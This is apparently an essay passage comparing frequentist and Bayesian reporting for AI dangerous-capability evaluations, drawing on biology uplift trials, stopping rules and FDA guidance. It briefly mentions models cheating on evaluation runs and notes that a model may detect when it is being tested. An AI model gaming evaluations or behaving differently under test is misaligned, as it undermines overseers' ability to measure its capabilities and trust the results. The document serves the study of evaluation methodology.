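The skill term is necessary because successes clustered in the same people. If success at cloning and at virus production were unrelated, only about two people in each arm would have completed the core sequence, even allowing for the rule that participants had to keep cells alive before attempting virus production. Instead, four people in one arm and five in the other completed it. In cross-validation, which scores how well each model predicts data left out of the fit, both models with a skill term did far better than both without. The scores for separate and pooled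 task effects were much closer, at −310.8 and −309.0. By a common rule of thumb, a gap under 4 is too small to matter.

A second Bayesian analysis used partial progress. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into steps and estimated how much more likely people with models were to reach a later step. The probability that models helped ranged from 80.9% to 96.4%, depending on the task. The model arm was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, but these comparisons are far from independent. Nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry through.

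### Was it the prior or the extra data?

A Bayesian can also analyse the primary outcome alone. A uniform prior on each arm's success rate gives posteriors of Beta(5, 74) for the model arm and Beta(6, 72) for the internet arm, and a 36% probability that the model arm has the higher rate.

A sceptic might instead be 95% sure beforehand that the risk ratio is between 0.5 and 2. She would end up at 43%, because her prior gets more than three quarters of the weight. Someone who trusted the forecasters might centre a prior of the same width on their ratio of 2.25. Both calculations treat the likelihood as normal on the log scale. The doubling figures in the last two rows are estimates from the published intervals.

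| Analysis | Any uplift | At least a doubling | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome, uniform priors | 36% | 7% | 0.24 to 2.7 |
| Primary outcome, sceptical prior | 43% | 1% | 0.52 to 1.7 |
| Primary outcome, forecasters' prior | 97% | 35% | 0.96 to 3.3 |
| Hong and colleagues, core sequence | 78% | about 7% | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Hong and colleagues, new task | 86% | about 13% | 0.74 to 2.62 |

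The probability of uplift is below 50% under both the uniform and the sceptical prior, because neither prior favours one arm and the model arm had the worse result. The published 78% must therefore come from the other tasks and the assumptions that connect them, unless the unstated priors favoured uplift, which "weakly informative" priors normally wouldn't. The forecasters' prior gives an even higher figure from the primary outcome alone, but it put the probability of uplift at 99% before the trial, and nine successes were too few to change that much.

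The first and fourth rows give very different probabilities of any uplift, 36% and 78%, but about the same probability of a doubling. For a policy concerned with large effects, the two analyses of the core sequence therefore give mostly similar results. They differ on whether models gave novices a modest advantage or none, and the primary outcome has too few successes to settle that.

### What the later choice costs

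A posterior is conditional on the model, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing that model after seeing the data. Hong and colleagues limited this problem by choosing the model on predictive accuracy rather than on the size of the effect, and by labelling the analysis as post hoc. They report that all four models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, although the estimates for single tasks differed. The four models differ in structure, and the paper reports no comparable check with different priors.

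Such a check would be most useful for the hypothetical new task, because its interval depends on how much the effect of model access varies between tasks. Five tasks, like the five practice networks, provide little information about that variation. The prior on it could therefore noticeably move the interval's limits, including the upper limit of 2.62, which the paper describes as likely ruling out larger effects.

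Pooling the five tasks also involves judgement. One of them, micropipetting, was a warm-up exercise outside the core sequence. Participants chose how to divide their time, and those who struggled with cell culture had less chance to attempt virus production. An advantage on one task could therefore lead to an advantage on another, which makes the five results less independent than they look. If a person must complete the whole sequence to be dangerous, help with separate steps may not matter much.

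Active Site's public summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, does not clearly separate the two analyses. It gives the completion rates of 5% and 7%, then a best estimate of uplift between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range matches the post-hoc credible interval for the core sequence, not the much wider confidence interval from the planned analysis. A reader would assume that the rates and the range both came from the nine successes.

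### Reassurance and warning

After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters again estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. Parry and colleagues report that 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Part of the drop may be unrelated to uplift, since novices without models also did worse than predicted.

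Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, takes a similar view in his post for METR. He thinks the trial suggests a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. However, he warns that trials might underestimate what models can do in the real world because participants may be slow to learn how to use them, which is a form of weak elicitation. For example, 40% of participants in the model arm never uploaded an image.

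Others stressed the signs of uplift. The Connected Ideas Project, a newsletter, argues that "the models don't matter" would be the wrong lesson, citing the faster progress in cell culture and the estimate of about 1.4. That reading is fair if it includes the uncertainty, since the same posterior gives about a one in seven chance that models don't help on a typical task.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the trial with one by Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI and SecureBio, in which novices answered biology questions on a computer. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The two trials have different estimands, so their results don't conflict. The post concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. Reanalysing the data from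 the first trial's 153 participants could not have shown this, because all of them had to do the laboratory work by hand.

### OpenAI's trial of 2024

The argument over non-significant uplift began two years earlier with OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which describes a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. All participants wrote answers to five research tasks, and expert graders who didn't know which answers had involved GPT-4 scored them for accuracy on a ten-point scale. Experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 higher than students without it.

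OpenAI ran one-sided t-tests for every measure, task and group, and found no significant difference after a Bonferroni correction. The correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests to limit false positives from running many of them. OpenAI doesn't give the resulting threshold. With five measures, five tasks and two groups, there could have been 50 tests, which would lower a threshold of 0.05 to 0.001. For 25 people per arm, a test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 threshold would have only about a 25% chance at 0.001.

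OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called the footnote "extremely dubious". He argued that anyone could see that people with GPT-4 did better in almost every condition, and that a gain of 0.88 points was large. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) described the correction as the core of the dispute and asked whether statistical significance was the right focus.

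The critics were right that a correction against false positives is a poor basis for reassurance. But the correction wasn't arbitrary, because 50 uncorrected tests would give two or three false positives on average even if GPT-4 had no effect. It would have been better to name total accuracy as the primary outcome beforehand, because the results can influence a choice made afterward.

OpenAI had anticipated much of the criticism. Its report says that GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information" about biological threats. It also says that missing a real risk could do far more harm than a false alarm, and calls for statistical methods that reflect this. Some coverage left out these qualifications. The news item *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* reported that GPT-4 posed "negligible additional risk", which treats a failure to reach significance as evidence of no effect.

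A posterior would have made that mistake harder to make. For a difference between two averages, the one-sided p-value equals the posterior probability of no uplift under a flat prior. If OpenAI's footnote refers to the usual 5% level, the same scores imply at least a 95% probability, under that prior, that GPT-4 raised total accuracy. A sceptical prior centred on zero, with as much weight as the data, would lower a probability of exactly 95% to about 88%. These probabilities don't show whether a gain of under one point on a ten-point scale makes anyone more dangerous, and OpenAI said that nobody yet knew how to set such a threshold.

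### Trials with ten people

Most other evidence from physical laboratories is even more limited. Hong and colleagues write that earlier hands-on studies, including one from Anthropic in 2025, were rare and had ten or fewer participants, ran for a short period, or both.

With so few people, Fisher's test and a posterior can seem to disagree, as they did for the two versions of Mythos. Suppose that in a hypothetical pilot, four of five people succeed with a model and one of five succeeds without it. The one-sided p-value is 0.10, while uniform priors give a 96% probability that the model helps. The 95% credible interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +82 percentage points, and would be more useful to a safety team than either the p-value or the probability.

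## What speaks for and against reporting posteriors?

After ten failures on the practice network, the developer has to clear the model or hold it back. Luettgau and colleagues argue that such decisions need probabilistic criteria, because a bare score gives no guidance close to a threshold. Written out as premises and a conclusion, their case for a posterior is roughly this:

1. Whether to clear the model depends on how probable it is that θ exceeds 20%, and on the costs of the two possible mistakes.
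2. A confidence interval does not supply that probability.
3. A posterior does.
4. So a developer who has to decide should compute a posterior.

Arawjo chose a frequentist framing for evalstats, but in a section headed "Why not Bayesian?" he concedes that posterior statements are closer to how practitioners already read, or misread, confidence intervals.

The usual reply is that the probability holds only for people who accept the prior. After the same ten failures, the three evaluators in the running example put the probability that θ exceeds 20% at 1.4%, 8.6% and 50%. A developer deciding alone can use her own figure, but a published evaluation also has to be useful to regulators, customers and competitors who may start from other priors.

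A frequentist can also reject the first premise. The developer could adopt a rule before testing, such as "make 14 runs and clear the model only if all of them fail". A model exactly at the threshold would pass this test 4.4% of the time, and anyone can check that figure without a prior. But Abraham Wald showed in the 1940s that, under broad conditions, any decision rule that no other rule improves on matches a Bayesian rule for some prior, or a limit of such rules. An evaluator with a uniform prior would choose the 14-run rule if she thought a miss was between about 5 and 27 times as bad as a needless delay. So a developer who adopts the rule still accepts a trade-off between the two mistakes, even if she never writes down a prior or how bad she considers each mistake.

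Posteriors are also easier to feed into a larger risk estimate. Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks for cyber risk, in which evaluation results inform the probabilities of individual steps in an attack. With a uniform prior and ten failures in ten attempts, the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in ten further attempts is 10/21, or 48%. An analyst can combine that number with estimates for the other steps, which she can't do directly with a confidence interval. The prior then affects the final risk estimate, so it has to be stated there too.

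### Does it matter why the runs stopped?

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model's success rate is below 50%, and the model succeeds in 3 of 12 runs. A one-sided test uses the probability of a result at least this low if the true rate were 50%. That probability depends on what other results the experiment could have produced.

If she planned 12 runs, the relevant results are three or fewer successes in 12:

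(1 + 12 + 66 + 220) / 4,096 = 0.073

If she planned to stop at the third success, the relevant results are those in which the third success took 12 runs or more. That means at most two successes in the first 11:

(1 + 11 + 55) / 2,048 = 0.033

At the usual 5% level, the same 12 runs give a significant result under one plan but not the other. Dennis Lindley and Lawrence Phillips made the coin-toss version of this example famous in 1976.

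The likelihood is 220 · θ³(1 − θ)⁹ under the first plan and 55 · θ³(1 − θ)⁹ under the second. The constants cancel in Bayes' rule, so with a uniform prior the posterior is Beta(4, 10) either way, and the probability that θ is 50% or more is 4.6%. Bayesians argue that the developer's intentions are not evidence about the model, and that two evaluators with the same 12 results should therefore draw the same conclusion. This is useful when an evaluation ends because the budget ran out or access to the model expired, since nobody can then say exactly which other results were possible.

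Jeffreys' rule, a common way to choose a prior, makes the posterior depend on the stopping rule because it derives the prior from the design of the experiment. It gives Beta(½, ½) for a fixed number of runs, but a prior proportional to θ⁻¹(1 − θ)^(−½) for stopping at a set number of successes. With 3 successes in 12 runs, the posterior means are 26.9% and 24.0% respectively. An evaluator who wants to avoid this difference has to choose a prior that doesn't depend on the stopping rule.

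The more serious objection is that stopping at will can mislead. If the developer checks after every run and clears the model as soon as the uniform-prior probability that θ exceeds 20% is below 5%, she can stop after 13 runs with no successes, 21 with one, 29 with two, and so on. A model whose θ is exactly 20% has a 5.5% chance of being cleared after 13 runs and about a 14% chance of being cleared within the first 49. If she keeps running the test indefinitely, she will eventually clear it.

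A Bayesian can answer that the posterior is still correct on average over the prior. If the success rates of the models she tests follow a uniform distribution, at most 5% of those she clears will be above the threshold, however she decides when to stop. That defence fails if the prior is wrong. If most of her models are slightly above 20%, stopping whenever she likes more than doubles the number of dangerous models she clears within 49 runs.

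Frequentists have their own solution, the confidence sequence, which Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced in 1967. It gives an interval after each run, and with 95% probability all of the intervals contain the true rate, so the evaluator can stop whenever she likes. One simple version keeps every θ at which the density of the uniform-prior posterior is above 0.05. Although the calculation uses a prior, the guarantee holds for every true rate, and a badly chosen prior only makes the intervals wider.

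This protection requires more runs. After ten failures in ten runs, the interval extends from 0% to 42%, while the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval ends at 31%. Ruling out a 20% success rate takes 29 straight failures instead of 17.

### Many tests at once

Luettgau and colleagues claim a similar advantage when there are many comparisons. An evaluator who runs significance tests on 50 tasks has to correct for the number of tests, as OpenAI did in its 2024 biology trial. HiBayES estimates all the rates together in a hierarchical model, so it needs no separate correction.

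This protection comes from partial pooling, though, so separate posteriors don't have it. For example, a model with a true success rate of 10% on each of 50 tasks may happen to succeed in four of ten attempts on one of them. With a separate uniform prior for that task, the posterior probability that its success rate exceeds 20% is 95%, which is a false alarm.

### A guarantee for every true rate

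The main argument for frequentist intervals is that their coverage doesn't depend on a prior:

1. People who read a safety evaluation disagree about what to expect from the model.
2. A Clopper-Pearson interval has at least 95% coverage at every true rate, so all of them can accept the guarantee.
3. A credible interval has no such guarantee at each rate.
4. So a published evaluation should report the confidence interval.

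The argument goes back to Neyman. Bradley Efron, in *Why Isn't Everyone a Bayesian?* (1986), counted objectivity and ease of use among the main reasons for the success of frequentist methods. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals but, citing Efron, warn that an informative prior can be arbitrary and can bias the result. They add that such a prior gives the best coverage and the narrowest intervals only if it matches the truth, which evaluators seldom know.

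The reply is that the guarantee covers the procedure, and we may learn little from it about the result at hand. Morey and his co-authors illustrate this with a lost submarine that is 10 metres long and has a rescue hatch exactly in the middle. Two bubbles rise from random points along its length. The stretch between the bubbles is a valid 50% confidence interval for the position of the hatch, because the bubbles come from opposite halves half the time.

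If the rescuers see the bubbles 6 metres apart, they can be 100% certain that the hatch is between the bubbles, because each half is only 5 metres long. If the bubbles are half a metre apart, the hatch could be anywhere in a stretch of 9.5 metres, so for rescuers with no other information, the interval has about a 5% chance of containing it. The 50% figure is correct on average over all possible pairs of bubbles, but badly wrong for both of these pairs.

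Standard intervals for success rates don't fail this badly. If a model fails all ten attempts, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 30.8%, and an evaluator with a uniform prior gives a 1.7% probability that the success rate θ is higher. An evaluator who uses a Beta(3, 1) prior because she knows the model has solved harder tasks gives 18%. She can accept that the procedure's upper limit falls below θ at most 2.5% of the time and still reasonably doubt this one.

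Luettgau and colleagues add that conventional methods also contain a hidden prior, because maximum-likelihood estimation assumes a uniform distribution over the parameters. Their argument applies to the estimate but not to the coverage of a Clopper-Pearson interval, which doesn't depend on any prior.

Arawjo's reasons for staying frequentist are mostly practical. Priors can be hard for users to construct, many Bayesian methods need more computation, some Bayesian intervals in his tests were too wide, and parts of his audience expect frequentist output. These reasons matter little for a single success rate, where the evaluator only adds two numbers to the counts. They matter more for hierarchical models, where few users could say what a HalfNormal(0.1) prior on the spread between tasks implies. Arawjo also counts his own recommendation of a Bayesian interval for paired scores on a rating scale,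 the default in evalstats, as a point in favour of Bayesian methods.

### Who chooses the prior?

A developer who makes money from a release has a reason to prefer a prior that clears the model. With ten runs, the prior can determine whether the model is cleared. Sceptics conclude that readers should not rely on a posterior whose prior the developer chose. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek describe the same concern about drug companies in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, a March 2026 commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*.

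The choice of prior needn't look suspicious. Suppose a developer has tested five earlier models on the practice network, ten runs each, with 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 successes from oldest to newest. She starts with a uniform prior, adds some of these results at full weight, and then adds the new model's ten failures. If she uses the three oldest models, the posterior probability that θ exceeds 20% is about 0.01%. If she uses only the newest of the five, it is about 59%. She could defend either prior as "based on previous evaluations".

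Defenders of posteriors reply that frequentist reports are open to the same abuse. In OpenAI's laboratory know-how test, different ways of scoring refusals moved the probability that Astra was above the threshold from 0.1% to 97%. METR's treatment of cheating runs changed one time horizon by a factor of at least 24. A developer could also choose an easier or harder test, a smaller token budget, or a convenient reason to exclude runs. A reader who dislikes a stated prior can replace it in seconds, but can't tell from the count how the model would have done with ten times as many tokens.

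This reply shows that banning priors would not make evaluations trustworthy, but it doesn't show that priors are harmless, because a Bayesian report adds the prior to all the other choices. The reply also depends on the prior being easy to find, and the text of the largest laboratory uplift trial gave no values for its "weakly informative" priors. Gelman and colleagues propose stating the prior clearly and letting readers assess its influence on the result. For dangerous capabilities, it would also help if someone with no stake in the release chose the priors, or at least approved them.

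### Comparing reports that use different priors

Readers also want to compare models from different developers, but different priors can reverse the order of the raw results. Suppose one developer uses a Beta(1, 9) prior and its model succeeds once in ten runs, while another uses a uniform prior and its model fails all ten. The first developer would report an 8.3% probability that its model's success rate exceeds the 20% threshold, and the second would report 8.6%. The first model would look marginally safer even though it was the only one that succeeded.

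Andrew Gelman, a prominent Bayesian, presented this kind of complaint in *Objections to Bayesian statistics* (2008), writing as an imaginary opponent. The opponent objects that subjective priors don't transfer well from person to person, and that there is no good principle for choosing a neutral one. The uniform and Jeffreys priors give different posteriors after ten clean runs, which supports the second objection.

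When there is one task, publishing the counts solves most of the problem, because readers can apply a common prior to both models. Frequentist reports need the counts too. If a model fails all ten attempts, the upper 95% limit on its success rate can range from 25.9% to 30.8%, depending on the method and on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided.

A hierarchical model's estimate for one task depends on the results for all the others, so readers need the full data and code, not just the counts. They also have to be careful when combining published posteriors. If two reports on the same AI model both start from a Beta(1, 9) prior, multiplying their posteriors counts the prior's ten imagined runs twice.

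### What drug regulators ask for

Drug regulation has dealt with interested parties and small samples for decades. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is a draft and not legally binding, but it sets out in detail how a company can base its main conclusion on a posterior. The company declares success if

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. The draft describes three ways to set these values.

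One way to choose c is to calibrate it so that a drug with no effect would pass at most 2.5% of the time, the usual limit in frequentist trials. Another is to take the posterior at face value. If the probability of benefit is 98%, the probability that the drug doesn't work is 2%, and the company and the agency consider whether that is low enough. The third is to weigh the harms of approving a useless drug against those of rejecting a good one, as in the running example's 5% rule.

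For the developer, calibration would mean that a model exactly at the 20% threshold is cleared at most 2.5% of the time. Ten runs cannot meet this standard, because such a model fails all ten runs 10.7% of the time. She would need 17 runs with no successes.

Calibration also removes nearly all the influence of the prior. With 17 runs planned, an evaluator who starts from Beta(1, 9) would put 2.3% probability above the threshold after one success, so she would clear the model at a 5% cut-off. To meet the 2.5% limit on errors, she has to lower her cut-off until a model with one success no longer passes. An evaluator with any other Beta prior ends up with the same rule, so what she learned from earlier models doesn't affect the verdict.

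The FDA therefore suggests calibration mainly for trials with neutral priors or complicated adaptive designs, and allows other criteria when the prior contains outside information. Gelman and colleagues call this a major break from the past and agree with its logic, because earlier studies may contradict the assumption of no effect. Others wanted the agency to be bolder or clearer. A January 2026 post on Gelman's blog, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, described the calibration option as not encouraging at first glance. According to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods*, the biotechnology trade group BIO asked the agency to spell out when it expects calibration and not to demand more paperwork for Bayesian trials than for traditional ones.

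When the FDA doesn't require calibration, companies can evaluate a trial design with two priors. The analysis prior goes into the final calculation. The design prior generates the true effects in simulated trials, and the FDA recommends trying several, including pessimistic ones. Companies can then count how many of the simulated drugs that passed were effective.

The same check works for the developer. Suppose she analyses ten runs with a Beta(1, 9) prior and a 5% cut-off, so she clears a model only if all ten fail. If the true rates follow that prior, 1.4% of the models she clears are above the threshold. The share is 8.6% if the rates are uniformly distributed and half if they follow Beta(3, 1).

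Several of the draft's safeguards address the selective use of earlier results:

- The company decides which kinds of study will count before it searches for them.
- It includes evidence that suggests the drug does not work.
- It explains what it did to avoid favouring the most positive studies.
- It reports the prior's effective sample size, the number of patients that the prior is worth.

For a Beta prior, the effective sample size is the number of pseudo-runs. In the example of the five earlier models, the first two safeguards would have ruled out a prior based only on the three models that never succeeded.

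The draft also warns against giving earlier data full weight. In some trials with children, the results from adults would meet the success criterion before any child had taken the drug, and might outweigh the trial's own results. The developer faced the same problem when 100 failures by an older model outweighed three successes in ten runs by its successor.

These methods have supported regulatory approvals, such as the FDA's 2022 approval of Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeated *C. difficile* infections. Rebyota's main analysis combined a phase 3 trial with data from an earlier phase 2 trial.

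### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Drug companies discuss their priors with the FDA before a trial, and the FDA can refuse to approve the drug. Frontier AI developers mostly choose their own tests and thresholds, as OpenAI did for Astra, so pre-registering a prior would protect readers less than in drug trials unless an outside body had to approve the prior.

The burden of proof also differs. A drug company has to show that an effect exists, so a weak trial normally counts against it. A developer who wants to clear a model has to show that a capability is absent or rare, which a weak test with a small token budget makes easier. The FDA describes "skeptical" priors that assign low probability to large benefits, for example when similar drugs have failed. A cautious prior for a dangerous capability should instead assign low probability to the model being safe. A prior copied from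 drug trials, with its probability concentrated near "no effect", would make the model easier to clear.

Earlier data also go out of date faster in AI than in drug trials, and a model, unlike a drug, may detect that it is being tested. The procedure for fixing and testing a prior applies to AI better than the numbers used in drug trials do. The 2.5% error limit is a convention of those trials, and AI developers would need to justify their own limit based on the harms involved.

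Regulators who avoid formal priors still rely on informal judgement. Gelman and colleagues note that the FDA already allows such judgement, and cite a survey of 912 applications in which the agency's decisions did not consistently refer to earlier reasoning. Some approvals after additional review were based on new interpretations of existing evidence instead of new evidence. METR used the long-term trend in a similarly informal way to judge GPT-5.6 Sol. A stated prior at least lets others see how much such background knowledge contributed.

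### A sample report for ten failures

An evaluator can use both approaches by publishing the raw counts, a frequentist interval with known coverage, and posteriors under several priors that she fixed in advance. But readers or the developer can then pick whichever number they like best, so she has to specify in the evaluation plan which one the verdict will be based on.

John Kruschke's *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (2021) are a useful template for the Bayesian part. He asks researchers to explain the model and the prior, describe the computation, summarise the posterior, justify any decision rule, test other priors and make the analysis reproducible. For a single success rate, all of this fits in two short tables. The set-up below is invented, like the rest of the running example.

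| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the model's success rate on this practice network above 20%? The result applies to this network only. |
| Plan | Ten runs, each in a fresh copy of the network, with up to 50 million tokens and no human help. No early stopping. |
| Raw result | 0 successes and 10 failures. No refusals, excluded runs or detected cheating. |
| Frequentist result | One-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit: 25.9%. |
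| Statistical model | Independent runs with the same success rate. Exact Beta posteriors, so no sampling was necessary. |
| Decision rule | Clear the model only if the probability above 20% is below 5% under all three priors. The 5% treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a delay. |
| Verdict | Not cleared. |
| Not covered | Better prompts or tools, larger budgets, other networks, and defenders who respond to the attack. |
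| Materials | Dated plan, full logs of all ten runs, and code. |

The second table shows how much depends on the prior:

| | Beta(1, 9) | Uniform | Beta(3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the prior | Earlier models failed on similar networks | Reference for comparing reports | The model has solved harder tasks |
| Pseudo-runs | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Above 20% before the runs | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| Chance of ten failures, predicted before the runs | 47% | 9% | 0.35% |
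| Above 20% after the runs | 1.4% | 8.6% | 50% |
| One-sided 95% upper limit | 14.6% | 23.8% | 41% |
| At least one success in ten more runs | 34% | 48% | 84% |

The row of predictions shows whether each prior conflicts with the data. Under Beta(3, 1), the chance of ten failures was only about 1 in 286. The model's success on harder tasks may have been a poor guide to this one, or something in the test, such as a broken tool, may have held it back. The count alone can't show which explanation is right, so the developer should read the logs before she dismisses the prior.

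Seventeen more failures would bring the probability below 5% under all three priors. The second batch would not need a correction for the first look at the data, because ten runs were too few to clear the model under this rule. A model exactly at the threshold would have to fail all 27 runs to be cleared, which happens about 0.2% of the time. If the developer repairs a broken tool after the first ten runs, though, those runs no longer measure the same success rate, and she has to restart the count.
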